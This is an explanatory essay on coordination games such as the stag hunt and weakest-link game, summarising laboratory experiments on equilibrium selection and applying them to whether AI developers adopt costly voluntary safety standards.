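# Reaching the best shared outcome without communication: laboratory coordination games and AI safety standards

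## Games with several stable outcomes

Suppose that several companies are developing advanced AI, and each must decide whether to follow a costly, voluntary safety standard, such as a rule on testing, safeguards or limits. Every company would follow the standard if the rest did, but none can be sure that the rest will. No company wants to follow it alone, because it would bear the cost and lose ground to its rivals, and would get little safety in return while they carried on as before. The companies could all end up following the standard, or none of them could.

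Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, call this kind of situation a coordination game. Since about 1990 experimental economists have paid people to play such games in laboratories, usually without letting them talk. In the same game, some groups settle on the outcome that is best for everyone and others on one that is worse for everyone. In 2010 Anna Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues reported groups that came close to the best outcome even in a game where that outcome is far from obvious. Whether real AI developers face payoffs like these is a separate question, which makes sense only once the structure of the payoffs is clear.

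A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The companies above have two such equilibria. If all of them follow the standard, none wants to drop it, and if none of them follows it, none wants to start alone. A stable outcome can therefore be bad for everyone. One equilibrium is *Pareto-superior* to another if it leaves some players better off and none worse off, and the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium is Pareto-superior to all the others in the game. For the companies, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one in which everyone follows the standard.

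Players achieve *tacit coordination* when they reach matching choices without exchanging messages. The obstacle is *strategic uncertainty*, or doubt about what the other players will do even when everybody knows the rules and the payoffs. A company can do more testing to reduce ordinary uncertainty about the world, such as whether a particular safeguard works, but testing won't show what its rivals will choose.

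### The stag hunt

The smallest game with this structure has two players and two choices. It is called the *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested it in the laboratory with the payoffs below, in points that stood for money. Each cell shows your earnings, and the other player faces the same table.

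| | The other makes the risky choice | The other makes the safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| **You make the risky choice** | 1,000 | 0 |
| **You make the safe choice** | 800 | 800 |

If both players make the risky choice, each earns 1,000. A player who switched alone to the safe choice would get 800, so neither wants to switch. If both make the safe choice, each earns 800, and a player who switched alone would get nothing. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and the first is payoff-dominant.

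How much trust does the risky choice need? Let *p* be the probability, in your judgement, that the other player makes the risky choice. The risky choice then earns you 1,000 × *p* on average, and the safe choice earns 800 whatever happens. The two are equal at *p* = 0.8, so the risky choice pays only if the other player is at least 80% likely to make it too. Put differently, you are staking a certain 800 to win an extra 200, and a bet like that needs odds of four to one. (This is the sum for a player who cares only about average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk would want more than 80%.)

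Each player has to predict what the other will do. Suppose Ann wants to earn the 1,000. She should make the risky choice only if she thinks Bob is at least 80% likely to make it too, and Bob will make it only if he thinks the same of her. So Ann also has to estimate how likely Bob thinks she is to make the risky choice, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Both players can therefore sensibly choose the 800, even if each wants the better outcome and knows that the other does too.

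Three more terms describe how attractive the safe choice is. The safe choice is the *secure action* because its worst possible payoff is higher (800, against 0 for the risky choice). The equilibrium in which both players choose it is *risk-dominant* because a player who thinks the other equally likely to choose either action expects 800 from the safe choice and 500 from the risky one. The *basin of attraction* of the risky choice is the highest probability of the other player choosing safe at which the risky choice is still worth making. In this game it is 20%. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives the same figure in comparing this game with other stag hunts.

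People who played the game for money mostly ended up with the safe choice. Crawford (1998) reports in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that the Cooper group's players almost never reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium without messages. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, repeated the game at the University of Manchester. They seated ten people in each of two rooms, read the same instructions aloud in both, and had everyone play ten rounds by computer, each against a different person from the other room. Players could not talk or build a reputation with a partner. Over two such sessions, both players made the risky choice in 2% of pairings.

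A later repetition had more mixed results. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) ran three sessions without messages, each with ten people who played 40 rounds against randomly drawn partners. Two sessions drifted to the safe equilibrium, and the third went to the payoff-dominant one. Across all three, players made the risky choice 42% of the time overall and 30% of the time in the last ten rounds. Three sessions are too few to estimate how often groups succeed, but they show that groups playing with this payoff table do not always reach the worse outcome.

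### The weakest-link game

AI development involves more than two companies, and a standard can ask for more or less care. The *weakest-link game*, also called the minimum-effort game, allows for both. Each player in a group picks an effort level, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest level that anyone picked:

earnings = *a* × (lowest effort in the group) − *b* × (own effort) + *c*, where *a* is larger than *b* and *b* is larger than zero.

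In the original experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), players chose effort levels from 1 to 7. The earnings table, as reprinted in *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), fits the formula with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.6. Each player earns 1.30 if everyone picks 7 and 0.70 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns 0.10.

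Every level from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium when the whole group picks it. If everybody picks 4, a player who moves up to 5 pays another 0.1 for effort and gains nothing, because the lowest effort is still 4. A player who moves down to 3 saves 0.1 on effort but loses 0.2 because the minimum falls. So nobody moves, although everyone would earn more if they all picked 5, and still more at 6 or 7. The secure action is 1, which guarantees 0.70 whatever the others do, and the large groups in the original experiment quickly fell to that level.

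The stag hunt of Cooper and colleagues is the same game with two players and two effort levels. If the safe choice is effort 1, the risky choice is effort 2, and *a* = 1,000, *b* = 800 and *c* = 600, the formula gives the payoffs of 1,000, 800 and 0 in the table above. The 80% threshold is *b* divided by *a*, or what a player gives up for one more unit of effort as a share of what that unit brings in when the other player matches it. The larger this share, the more confident a player must be that the other will also make the risky choice.

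### Why this is not the prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the problem of safety standards as a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. In a single play, trust can solve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma, because in the dilemma a player gains by defecting even when the other cooperates.

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2002) compare the two games, using payoffs that make them easy to compare. They call the choices "cooperate" and "defect" in both games. In the stag hunt, cooperating is risky and defecting is safe.

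| What happens | Your payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 70 | 70 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 10 | 10 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 80 | 55 |
| Both defect | 40 | 55 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 10 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 30 more if the other player defects. The advantage of defecting shrinks as a player becomes more confident that the other will cooperate, but even a player who is certain of it earns 10 more by defecting. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and get 40 each.

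In the stag hunt, cooperating earns a player 15 more than defecting if the other player cooperates, and 45 less if the other player defects. The two choices have equal expected earnings when the other player is 75% likely to cooperate, and above that probability cooperating earns more on average. A player with good enough reason to expect cooperation therefore needs neither altruism nor enforcement to cooperate.

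If AI developers were in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a convincing assurance that every rival will follow the standard would give each of them a chance to profit by breaking it, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, would help. In a stag hunt, the assurance would be enough to make following the standard each developer's best choice. The distinction between the games is less sharp when the same players meet repeatedly, since a player who defects today may do worse in later rounds. Dal Bó and colleagues note that an indefinitely repeated game of cooperation, suitably simplified, reduces to a stag hunt, with sustained cooperation as the risky choice. Companies that deal with each other for years could therefore face a problem of trust even if each decision, taken alone, looked like a prisoner's dilemma.

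### Two ways to fail

Devetag and Ortmann point out that "coordination failure" covers two different events. Players may fail to reach any equilibrium, or they may reach one that is worse for them than another equilibrium. Researchers who study weakest-link games usually mean the latter.

In the Manchester experiment, 30% of the pairs that played the 1,000/800/0 game without messages failed to match, so one player made the risky choice and got nothing while the other took 800. Another 2% matched on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and about 68% matched on the safe one. The failure rate is therefore 30% if failure means a mismatch, and 98% if it means missing the best outcome. A mismatch also earns the pair the least, 800 in total, compared with 1,600 when both play safe and 2,000 when both take the risk.

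A change that reduces one kind of failure can increase the other. Clark and colleagues also tried a version in which the safe choice earned 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not. When they let players make nonbinding announcements of their intentions beforehand, the share of pairs on the payoff-dominant equilibrium rose from 5.5% to 18.5%, but the share of mismatches also rose, from 27% to 47%. With safety standards, a mismatch leaves the careful company bearing the cost alone, while a poor match is an industry in which no company is careful or has a reason to start. An effort to move such an industry to a common standard may well produce some mismatches along the way.

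Researchers disagree about how common coordination failure is. In 2003, the economist Colin Camerer listed "Coordination failure is common" among the field's basic findings. Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the later experiments and concluded that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Much of the disagreement is about which games to count. Many of the successes in their review come from experiments that added messages, a fixed partner, a lower cost of effort or other features to the basic game, and they argue that these additions make the experiments more like ordinary life.

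### Predicting from the payoffs and predicting from the past

Both outcomes of the stag hunt are Nash equilibria, so equilibrium alone is not enough to predict which one two players will reach. The macroeconomist Robert Lucas wrote of this kind of problem in 1986 that "Economic theory does not resolve the question" (quoted in Duffy and Fehr). That prediction requires an additional rule, and economists have proposed two kinds, which *Deductive versus inductive equilibrium selection* (Haruvy and Stahl, 2004) calls deductive and inductive.

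A *deductive selection principle* predicts the equilibrium from the description of the game alone, before anyone has played. In the 1,000/800/0 game, the principle "players choose the secure action" predicts that both players play safe, while "players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium" predicts that neither does. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 theory of equilibrium selection introduced risk dominance, expected rational players to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in games like this one.

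An *inductive selection principle* predicts the equilibrium from earlier play and from how players adjust to it. In a simple version, everyone expects the next round to look like the last and picks whatever would earn the most if it did. Clark and colleagues ran a third version of their game in which the safe choice earned 900 against a safe partner and 700 against a risky one. The risky choice still earned 1,000 against a risky partner and nothing against a safe one, so it had the higher expected payoff only if the partner was more than 75% likely to make it too. In the session without messages, half the players made the risky choice in the first round. Against that population, the risky choice earns 500 on average and the safe one 800, so the rule predicts that players will move to the safe choice. They did, and after the sixth round nobody made the risky choice. The move took several rounds,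 perhaps because each player saw only their own partner's choice and had to learn about the rest one partner at a time. If nine in ten players had started with the risky choice, the rule would have predicted the payoff-dominant equilibrium for the same payoffs.

In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) tested two deductive principles, payoff dominance and security, and one inductive principle, historical precedent, in the same set of experiments. Each kind of principle has a gap that the other might fill. A principle based only on payoffs must make the same prediction for all three of Blume and colleagues' sessions, which had identical payoffs but ended in different outcomes. An inductive principle can trace each session to its final outcome, but only once the first round has been played. In Manchester,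 half the players took the risk in round one, when they had no history to go on, and a rule about past play cannot explain why the share was half rather than a tenth.

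## Predicting the outcome from the payoffs alone

In many stag hunts, payoff dominance predicts one outcome while security and risk dominance predict the other.

### Payoff dominance

Harsanyi and Selten made payoff dominance an axiom of rational play. The usual argument for it is that players who could talk would quickly agree on the best equilibrium, and since each of them knows this, they can act on that agreement without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) object in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that this argument comes close to assuming collective rationality from the start. It describes what the players would do as a pair, although each of them has to choose alone.

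Even when the right choice looks obvious, the payoffs alone don't give players a reason to make it. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) describes two software companies that must each pick one of two technical standards without consulting the other. They earn 2 each if both pick the better standard, 1 each if both pick the worse one, and nothing if they differ. Each company has a reason to pick the better standard only if it expects the other to do so, and since both are in the same position, this reasoning never gives either of them a reason to pick it. Yet in an experiment the paper cites, more than 96% of players coordinated on the better option. Payoff dominance, taken as an axiom that people choose the best equilibrium, predicts this result but doesn't explain it.

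The missing reason matters more in a stag hunt, because aiming for the best equilibrium can lower a player's payoff. Harsanyi and Selten discussed the version below at length. Here "stag" means the choice that leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and "hare" the other choice.

| | The other picks stag | The other picks hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **You pick hare** | 8 | 7 |

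Stag has the higher expected payoff here only if the other player is more than 7/8 likely to pick it too. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they knew their justification for this was open to question. Some years later Harsanyi reconsidered this game and gave up payoff dominance, accepting that it does not give players a reason for their choice.

Van Damme and Carlsson make the same point with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk it over.

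### Team reasoning

Supporters of *team reasoning* accept that the argument for payoff dominance is collective and defend it as such. A team reasoner asks what the players should do together, finds the combination of choices with the highest total payoff, and does their own part in it. In the stag hunt above, the two players earn a total of 18 if both pick stag, 14 if both pick hare, and 8 if they choose differently. Neither player begins by predicting the other, so the endless question of what each expects of the other doesn't arise.

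Pulford and colleagues think the main problem with team reasoning is that it means giving up an assumption used in the rest of game theory, that players choose what is best for themselves, given their own preferences. This need not trouble someone who believes that people think as teams. The evidence from stag hunts is a stronger objection. Under team reasoning, players should choose stag in every stag hunt, because two stag choices always have the highest total, yet both players chose stag in only 2% of the Manchester pairings. The theory therefore has to predict when people will think as a team.

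Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden looked for such conditions by comparing team reasoning with *level-k theory*, in which each player assumes that the others think less deeply. A level-1 player expects the others to choose at random, a level-2 player expects them to be level-1 players, and so on. In the game above, a level-1 player expects 7.5 from hare and 4.5 from stag, so they pick hare, and so do players at every higher level. Faillo and colleagues found that people reasoned collectively more readily when the best outcome for the group also gave more equal payoffs than the alternatives. They suggest that no single theory explains coordination.

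Pulford and colleagues prefer an explanation in which players still pursue their own payoffs. A player imagines that the other will foresee any choice and make the best reply to it. Stag would then earn 9 and hare would earn 7, so the player picks stag. In their experiments, people's choices in various three-option games were consistent with this reasoning, though players tended to use other rules when it led to small payoffs. In stag hunts, this explanation has the same weakness as team reasoning, because both always predict stag.

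### Security and risk dominance

In the 9/0/8/7 game the secure action is hare, which guarantees 7. The principle of security does not depend on how likely the worst case is, or on what a player gives up to avoid it. If two players who both picked stag earned 9,000 each instead of 9, the principle would still predict hare. In the software companies' game it makes no prediction, because both standards have a worst payoff of zero.

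Risk dominance uses all four payoffs, and it also selects hare in this game. If the other player is equally likely to choose either action, hare has an expected payoff of 7.5 and stag 4.5. In a symmetric two-player game, it is quicker to compare how much a player loses by being the only one to switch away from each equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss, which here is hare (7, against 1 for stag).

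Harsanyi and Selten derived the equal odds by imagining an outside observer. In a simple stag hunt, hare always earns *x*, a number between 0 and 1, while stag earns 1 if both players pick it and 0 otherwise. A player will pick stag if they think the probability that the other will do so is above *x*. The observer doesn't know what the players believe, treats every belief from 0 to 1 as equally probable, and so predicts that each player will pick stag with probability 1 − *x*. If the players start from that prediction too, stag earns them 1 − *x* on average and hare earns *x*, so stag is the better choice only when *x* is below one half. The argument depends on treating all beliefs as equally probable, and van Damme and Carlsson find this kind of assumption somewhat ad hoc.

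### Slight doubt about the payoffs

Van Damme and Carlsson drop that assumption. In a *global game*, each player has only a private estimate of *x*, the value of hare, with a small random error. The true value could be above 1, in which case hare is better whatever the other player does, or below 0, in which case stag is.

Suppose Ann's estimate is just below 1. She would pick stag if she were sure Bob would too. But Bob's estimate is about as likely to be above hers as below it, so there is nearly an even chance that he has seen a value above 1 and will pick hare. Stag then earns Ann about 0.5 on average at best, and hare earns almost 1, so she picks hare. Bob reasons the same way, so both pick hare at estimates slightly below 1 as well as above it. The same argument then applies to a player whose estimate is just below this new, lower boundary. The boundary keeps moving down until hare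 is worth 0.5, where the two choices earn the same. Similar reasoning, starting with estimates below 0, extends the range in which both pick stag up to the same point.

The players therefore pick hare when it seems worth more than 0.5 and stag when it seems worth less, as risk dominance predicts. This holds however small the errors are. But the global-games argument and risk dominance agree in this way only when there are two players. If ten hunters must all cooperate to catch the stag, stag is risk-dominant when hare is worth less than about 0.18, while the global-games argument predicts stag only when hare is worth less than 0.1.

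The result also depends on what the players are unsure about. In the argument above, both estimate the same quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of coming across an unusually tempting hare. With two hunters and a 1% chance each, stag remains an equilibrium even if an ordinary hare is worth 0.99. They think the right version depends on the setting. Developers who each estimate the industry-wide cost of a safety standard would resemble Ann and Bob. Developers who worry that a rival may have a private temptation to drop the standard would be more like the hunters, and the argument for predicting the safer equilibrium is weaker for them.

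### From a yes-or-no rule to a measure

Risk dominance puts every game into one of two classes, so a stag hunt that requires 51% confidence in the other player's cooperation falls into the same class as one that requires 99%. The basin of attraction measures the difference between them and has a simple formula.

Call the payoffs *R* if both players pick stag, *P* if both pick hare, *S* for picking stag alone and *T* for picking hare while the other picks stag. Now subtract *P* from every payoff and divide by *R* − *P*. Like a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, this moves the zero point and changes the size of the unit, and it doesn't affect which choice has the higher expected payoff. Two numbers are left to describe the game:

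| | The other picks stag | The other picks hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick stag** | 1 | −λ |
| **You pick hare** | 1 − Λ | 0 |

Λ = (*R* − *T*)/(*R* − *P*) is what a player loses by leaving the stag equilibrium alone, and λ = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*) is what a player loses by leaving the hare equilibrium alone. If the other player picks hare with probability *q*, stag earns (1 − *q*) − *q*λ on average and hare earns (1 − *q*)(1 − Λ). Stag is better when (1 − *q*)Λ is larger than *q*λ, which means when

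*q* < Λ/(Λ + λ).

The right-hand side is the basin of attraction of stag. In Harsanyi and Selten's game, Λ is (9 − 8)/(9 − 7) = 0.5 and λ is (7 − 0)/(9 − 7) = 3.5, so the basin is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than 50%.

### What people chose

Dal Bó and colleagues tested these principles on two datasets. They first pooled eight earlier experiments in which players changed partners and could not send messages. These experiments covered 970 people and 18 treatments, each with its own payoffs. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the treatments and stag in two.

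By round 8, the last round that every experiment reached, nobody picked stag in two of the treatments, so payoff dominance fails as a general rule. Risk dominance did better in the two treatments where it favoured stag, since most players there picked it. Where stag was not risk-dominant, the share who picked it ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions. Basin size accounted for the choices better. In a statistical model of round 8 that included basin size, whether stag was risk-dominant made no detectable difference, while a larger basin was associated with many more stag choices.

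In 72% of the treatments in the pooled data, the basin lay between 20% and 33%, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a much wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played 15 rounds, each time with a new partner. In every round they made choices in 16 stag hunts shown together on one screen. Two stag players always earned 90 each and two hare players 60 each, and the other two payoffs varied from game to game. Averaged over the 16 games, the share of stag choices fell from 61% in round 1 to 51% in round 15. The table gives the share for each game in round 15, with the basin of stag in brackets.

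| | Stag earns 40 against hare | Stag earns 30 against hare | Stag earns 20 against hare | Stag earns 10 against hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare earns 85 against stag** | 50% (20%) | 21% (14%) | 11% (11%) | 9% (9%) |
| **Hare earns 65 against stag** | 84% (56%) | 36% (45%) | 20% (38%) | 10% (33%) |
| **Hare earns 45 against stag** | 96% (69%) | 80% (60%) | 40% (53%) | 19% (47%) |
| **Hare earns 25 against stag** | 97% (76%) | 96% (68%) | 91% (62%) | 57% (57%) |

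Payoff dominance predicts stag in all 16 games, and a majority picked it in seven. Security predicts stag only in the two games at the bottom left, where the worst payoff from stag is higher than the worst from hare, so it misses five of those seven majorities. Risk dominance matches the majority choice in 14 games, with one wrong and one evenly split, which is better than Dal Bó and colleagues' criticism of it might suggest. But it cannot predict the size of the majority. Stag was risk-dominant in the game at the bottom right, yet 57% picked it there, compared with 97% at the other end of the row. Sessions of that same game also differed widely, with one rising above 90% stag and another falling below 20%.

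Basin size explains much of this variation, but it mispredicts some games. Two games with basins of 56% and 57% should have had nearly the same share of stag choices, but 84% of players picked stag in the first and 57% in the second. Half the players picked stag in a game with a basin of 20%, but only 19% did so in a game with a basin of 47%. In both comparisons, the game with more stag choices was the one in which a player who picked stag alone still earned 40. Players seem to have given the loss from picking stag alone more weight than the formula does.

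The payoffs also mattered more as play went on. In round 1 the shares ran from 39% to 84%, and by round 15 from 9% to 97%. The payoffs seem to influence first choices moderately and then determine how strongly experience pushes players one way or the other. If players had worked out the equilibrium from the payoffs before they began, the payoffs would probably have mattered at least as much in the first round as in the last.

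Dislike of risk does not seem to explain the results. Another 70 students played the same 16 games for lottery tickets, with each point raising their chance of winning $35 by one percentage point. With only one prize at stake, cautious and bold players should both try to collect as many points as possible. By round 15, these students' choices did not differ significantly from the first group's in any game.

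### One game at a time

Dal Bó and colleagues then had new groups each play only one of two games from the original 16, again for 15 rounds. Players picked stag significantly more often than when the same game was one of 16. In the game with a basin of 38%, where hare was risk-dominant, stag choices increased with experience and reached a high level. When people had played that game alongside the others, the share choosing stag had dropped to 20%.

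One possible explanation is that sixteen games are a lot to think about. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues added three choices between hare and stag to the single games, so that each game had five equilibria. People still played much as they did in the simple versions. This is evidence against the number of options being the cause, although sixteen separate games may be demanding in other ways.

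Dal Bó and colleagues found more support for the idea that choices in one game spill over into others. On the sixteen-game screen, players picked stag more often when the neighbouring games had larger basins. The effect was statistically significant in round 1 but not in round 15, though it did not clearly shrink. Such spillovers don't explain why people picked stag more often when they played a game in isolation. The neighbours of the two games had average basins of about 59% and 36%, close to the games' own 60% and 38% respectively, so there is no obvious reason why they would have lowered the share of stag choices so much. The cause remains unknown, but the finding still matters for predictions outside the laboratory because companies also deal with one another over many things at once.

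### The published version and later tests

The 2021 journal version is more cautious. The 2020 working paper concluded that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to pick stag. In the published abstract, Dal Bó and colleagues write instead that risk dominance leaves large variation unexplained, and that basin size explains part of it. According to Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, the published paper also reports that most individuals behaved as if they followed a threshold rule, such as picking stag whenever its basin is above a certain size. Silva thinks people apply such a rule to something other than the basin.

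Silva begins with two games from an experiment by Kendall. The basin of stag is about 46% in both, but the hare equilibrium pays almost as much as the stag equilibrium in one game and far less in the other. In the first round, 64% of players picked stag in the game with little to gain and 81% in the game with a lot to gain. By round 75, the shares were 50% and 88%. The basin formula doesn't reflect the gain from reaching the better equilibrium, *R* − *P*, because that gain is the denominator of both Λ and λ and cancels out.

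Silva proposes a measure that rises with this gain and falls with the risk of picking stag, and tests it on ten experiments with 33 games and 2,531 players. The measure predicted choices in the final round, and basin size added nothing detectable to a statistical model that already included it. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against basin size, because Silva includes only games in which hare is risk-dominant, so the basin of stag is never much above half. In the sixteen-game experiment, basin size had little effect in that range and a large effect above it. Silva's result is good evidence that the size of the gain matters, but weaker evidence that basin size doesn't.

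Other experiments also suggest that a single criterion is not enough to predict the outcome. Payoff dominance and risk dominance can fail even when they favor the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a game of this kind in which only half the players chose the action that leads to that equilibrium. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, had people play a series of one-shot games without feedback and asked what they expected others to do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each independently affected their choices. Differences in what people expected of others accounted for most of the effect of payoff dominance, which leaves only a small role for concern about others' earnings. Many people who pick stag may therefore do so simply because they expect others to pick it, rather than because they are team reasoners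 or altruists.

The payoffs do not determine who has such expectations. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that people who pick stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. They suggest that doubt about others affects these people less. Two groups with identical payoffs can therefore make different initial choices because their members differ.

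## Large groups and the weakest link

In the weakest-link game, each player has to trust the whole group, rather than one other person as in a two-person stag hunt, because one low choice reduces everyone's earnings. The best-known test of how people play it is a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, in which the same students played several versions of the game.

### The 1990 experiment

The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, who privately chose effort levels from 1 to 7. As described earlier, each unit of effort cost a player 10 cents, and each unit of the group's lowest effort earned everyone 20 cents. Each group played ten rounds without talking, and after each round the players normally learned only the lowest effort. Students had reason to choose carefully, since they could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

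*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the first choices as widely dispersed. Effort then fell fast, with 72% of the players dropping to effort 1 within ten rounds. In the tenth round, effort 1 was the most common choice in every group.

The students' later choices make it unlikely that they had misunderstood the game. Van Huyck and colleagues cut the cost of effort to zero and had the same groups keep playing, so choosing 7 could no longer lose anyone money, whatever the others did. In the first round of this version 84% of the players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did.

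The experimenters then restored the cost of effort. The players had just seen nearly everyone in their group choose 7 and had good reason to stay there, but within five rounds 84% of them had dropped to effort 1. Crawford concludes that the students understood their incentives and that doubt about one another caused the collapse. The free-effort rounds are good evidence for this, because the players and the rest of the payoffs were the same.

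In the last stage, the large groups split up, almost always into pairs, with the original payoffs. Some players kept the same partner throughout, and 90% of them reached effort 7 within seven rounds. Others got a new partner each round, and their choices showed no clear trend. All these players had already been through two collapses in a large group, so earlier success cannot explain why the lasting pairs did well.

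Keeping the same partner makes it worthwhile to risk a high choice. A player who chooses 7 while the other chooses 1 earns 10 cents, 60 cents less than the safe 70. If both choose 7 in one later round, each earns $1.30, which is 60 cents more than the safe amount and makes up the loss. If partners change every round, someone else may get the benefit. A member of a pair can also learn from trying a higher effort, because the minimum rises if the partner is already higher. In a group of 16 with several players at the bottom, one player who moves up doesn't raise the minimum and so learns almost nothing.

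### The arithmetic of group size

To see how group size matters, suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 earns you $1.30 if all the others choose 7, and 10 cents if even one of them doesn't. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do. So choosing 7 earns more on average only if the chance that *all* the others choose it is above 50%.

Suppose you think each other player is 95% likely to choose 7, independently of the rest. With one partner, choosing 7 earns you $1.24 on average. With 15 others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so choosing 7 earns you about 66 cents on average, which is less than the 70 cents you are sure to get by choosing 1.

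| Players in the group | Chance that all the others choose 7, if each is 95% likely to | How likely each of the others must be to choose 7 before it pays you |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 71% |
| 4 | 86% | 79% |
| 8 | 70% | 91% |
| 16 | 46% | 95.5% |

The required trust rises most between two players and three. Knez and Camerer found the same pattern in an experiment where effort cost as much as in the 1990 experiment. Coordination worsened steadily as groups grew, and it dropped most when a third player was added.

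The calculation assumes that the others choose independently. People who have heard the same instructions may well reason alike, so the chance that all of them choose 7 would be higher than the table suggests. But the other players can do the same calculation. Crawford points out that the resulting beliefs are self-confirming. Most people seem to regard the highest effort as a good bet in a small group and a bad one in a large group, so they choose low effort in large groups, and those groups fail to reach the best outcome.

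Crawford also compares a large group with a large population whose members meet in pairs. In a version with two effort levels, high effort is risky, but it is the better choice if the partner is more than 50% likely to match it. In the paired population, a player who chooses low effort harms only one partner at a time, and high effort remains the better choice as long as more than half the population chooses it. When everyone plays in a single group, one player choosing low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone else.

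### Why the cost of effort matters

The free-effort rounds show that cost can decide the outcome, but Nash equilibrium gives no hint of this for any cost above zero. It helps to write the game more simply as

payoff = (lowest effort in the group) − *c* × (own effort),

where *c* is the cost of one unit of effort as a share of what that unit earns each player when everyone supplies it. In the 1990 game *c* is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

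When all players choose the same effort level, a player who alone raises their effort by one unit loses *c*, and one who alone lowers it by one unit loses 1 − *c*. Every common effort level is therefore an equilibrium for any *c* between 0 and 1 and any number of players.

There are also equilibria in which players choose at random between two effort levels. In a pair, a player is willing to randomise only if the other picks the higher level with probability equal to the cost of effort, *c*, because only then do the two levels earn the same on average. Players would therefore choose the higher level more often when effort costs more. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, call this property perverse.

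The cost *c* does change how much a player loses by aiming too high or too low. If *c* is 0.01, aiming one unit too high loses 0.01 and aiming one unit too low loses 0.99, so a player who is unsure of the others should aim high. If *c* is 0.99, these losses are reversed and the player should aim low. For two players, this comparison is risk dominance, and it favours high effort when *c* is below one half.

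### The potential of the game

Economists have not agreed on how to extend risk dominance to larger groups and more choices. Goeree and Holt use a quantity called the *potential*. It is a single number, worked out from everybody's choices, with one special property: when one player changes their effort, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the weakest-link game the potential is

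*V* = (lowest effort in the group) − *c* × (sum of everyone's efforts).

If one player raises or lowers their effort, the other players' costs in the sum stay the same, so *V* moves with that player's payoff alone. When all *n* players choose the same effort *x*, the sum is *nx*, and

*V* = *x* − *ncx* = *x*(1 − *nc*).

The potential is greatest at the highest effort if *nc* is less than 1, and at the lowest effort if *nc* is more than 1. With ten players, the threshold is *c* = 0.1, the same as in the global-games argument for ten hunters.

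The potential differs from the group's total earnings, which at a common effort *x* are *nx*(1 − *c*) and always rise with *x*. The potential counts the benefit of the minimum once but the cost *n* times, so no player, and no group acting together, would want to maximise it. Goeree and Holt expect play to end up near its maximum because players make errors. Each player drifts toward efforts that pay better, and each such step raises the potential. Without errors the players could stop at any common effort, but random errors lead to a spread of choices that balances a high potential against randomness. The smaller the errors, the more the choices concentrate near the potential's maximum.

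The table sets this prediction against the 1990 results and Goeree and Holt's own experiments, in which effort ran from 110 to 170.

| Game | *n* | *c* | *nc* | Effort with the greatest potential | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, large groups | 14–16 | 0.5 | 7–8 | Lowest | 72% fell to the lowest effort |
| 1990, free effort | 14–16 | 0 | 0 | Highest | 96% reached the highest effort |
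| 1990, changing pairs | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No difference | No clear trend |
| Goeree and Holt, low-cost pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Highest | Average rose to 159 |
| Goeree and Holt, high-cost pairs | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Lowest | Average fell to 126 |
| Goeree and Holt, low-cost groups of three | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Highest | Effort rose to the top |
| Goeree and Holt, high-cost groups of three | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Lowest | Effort fell |

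The large groups of 1990 were far above the dividing line of *nc* = 1. With 16 players, *nc* would have fallen below 1 only if a unit of effort had cost less than 1.25 cents instead of 10. Five AI developers whose safety depended on the least careful of them would also be on the wrong side of the line unless extra care cost each of them less than a fifth of what each gained when all five took it.

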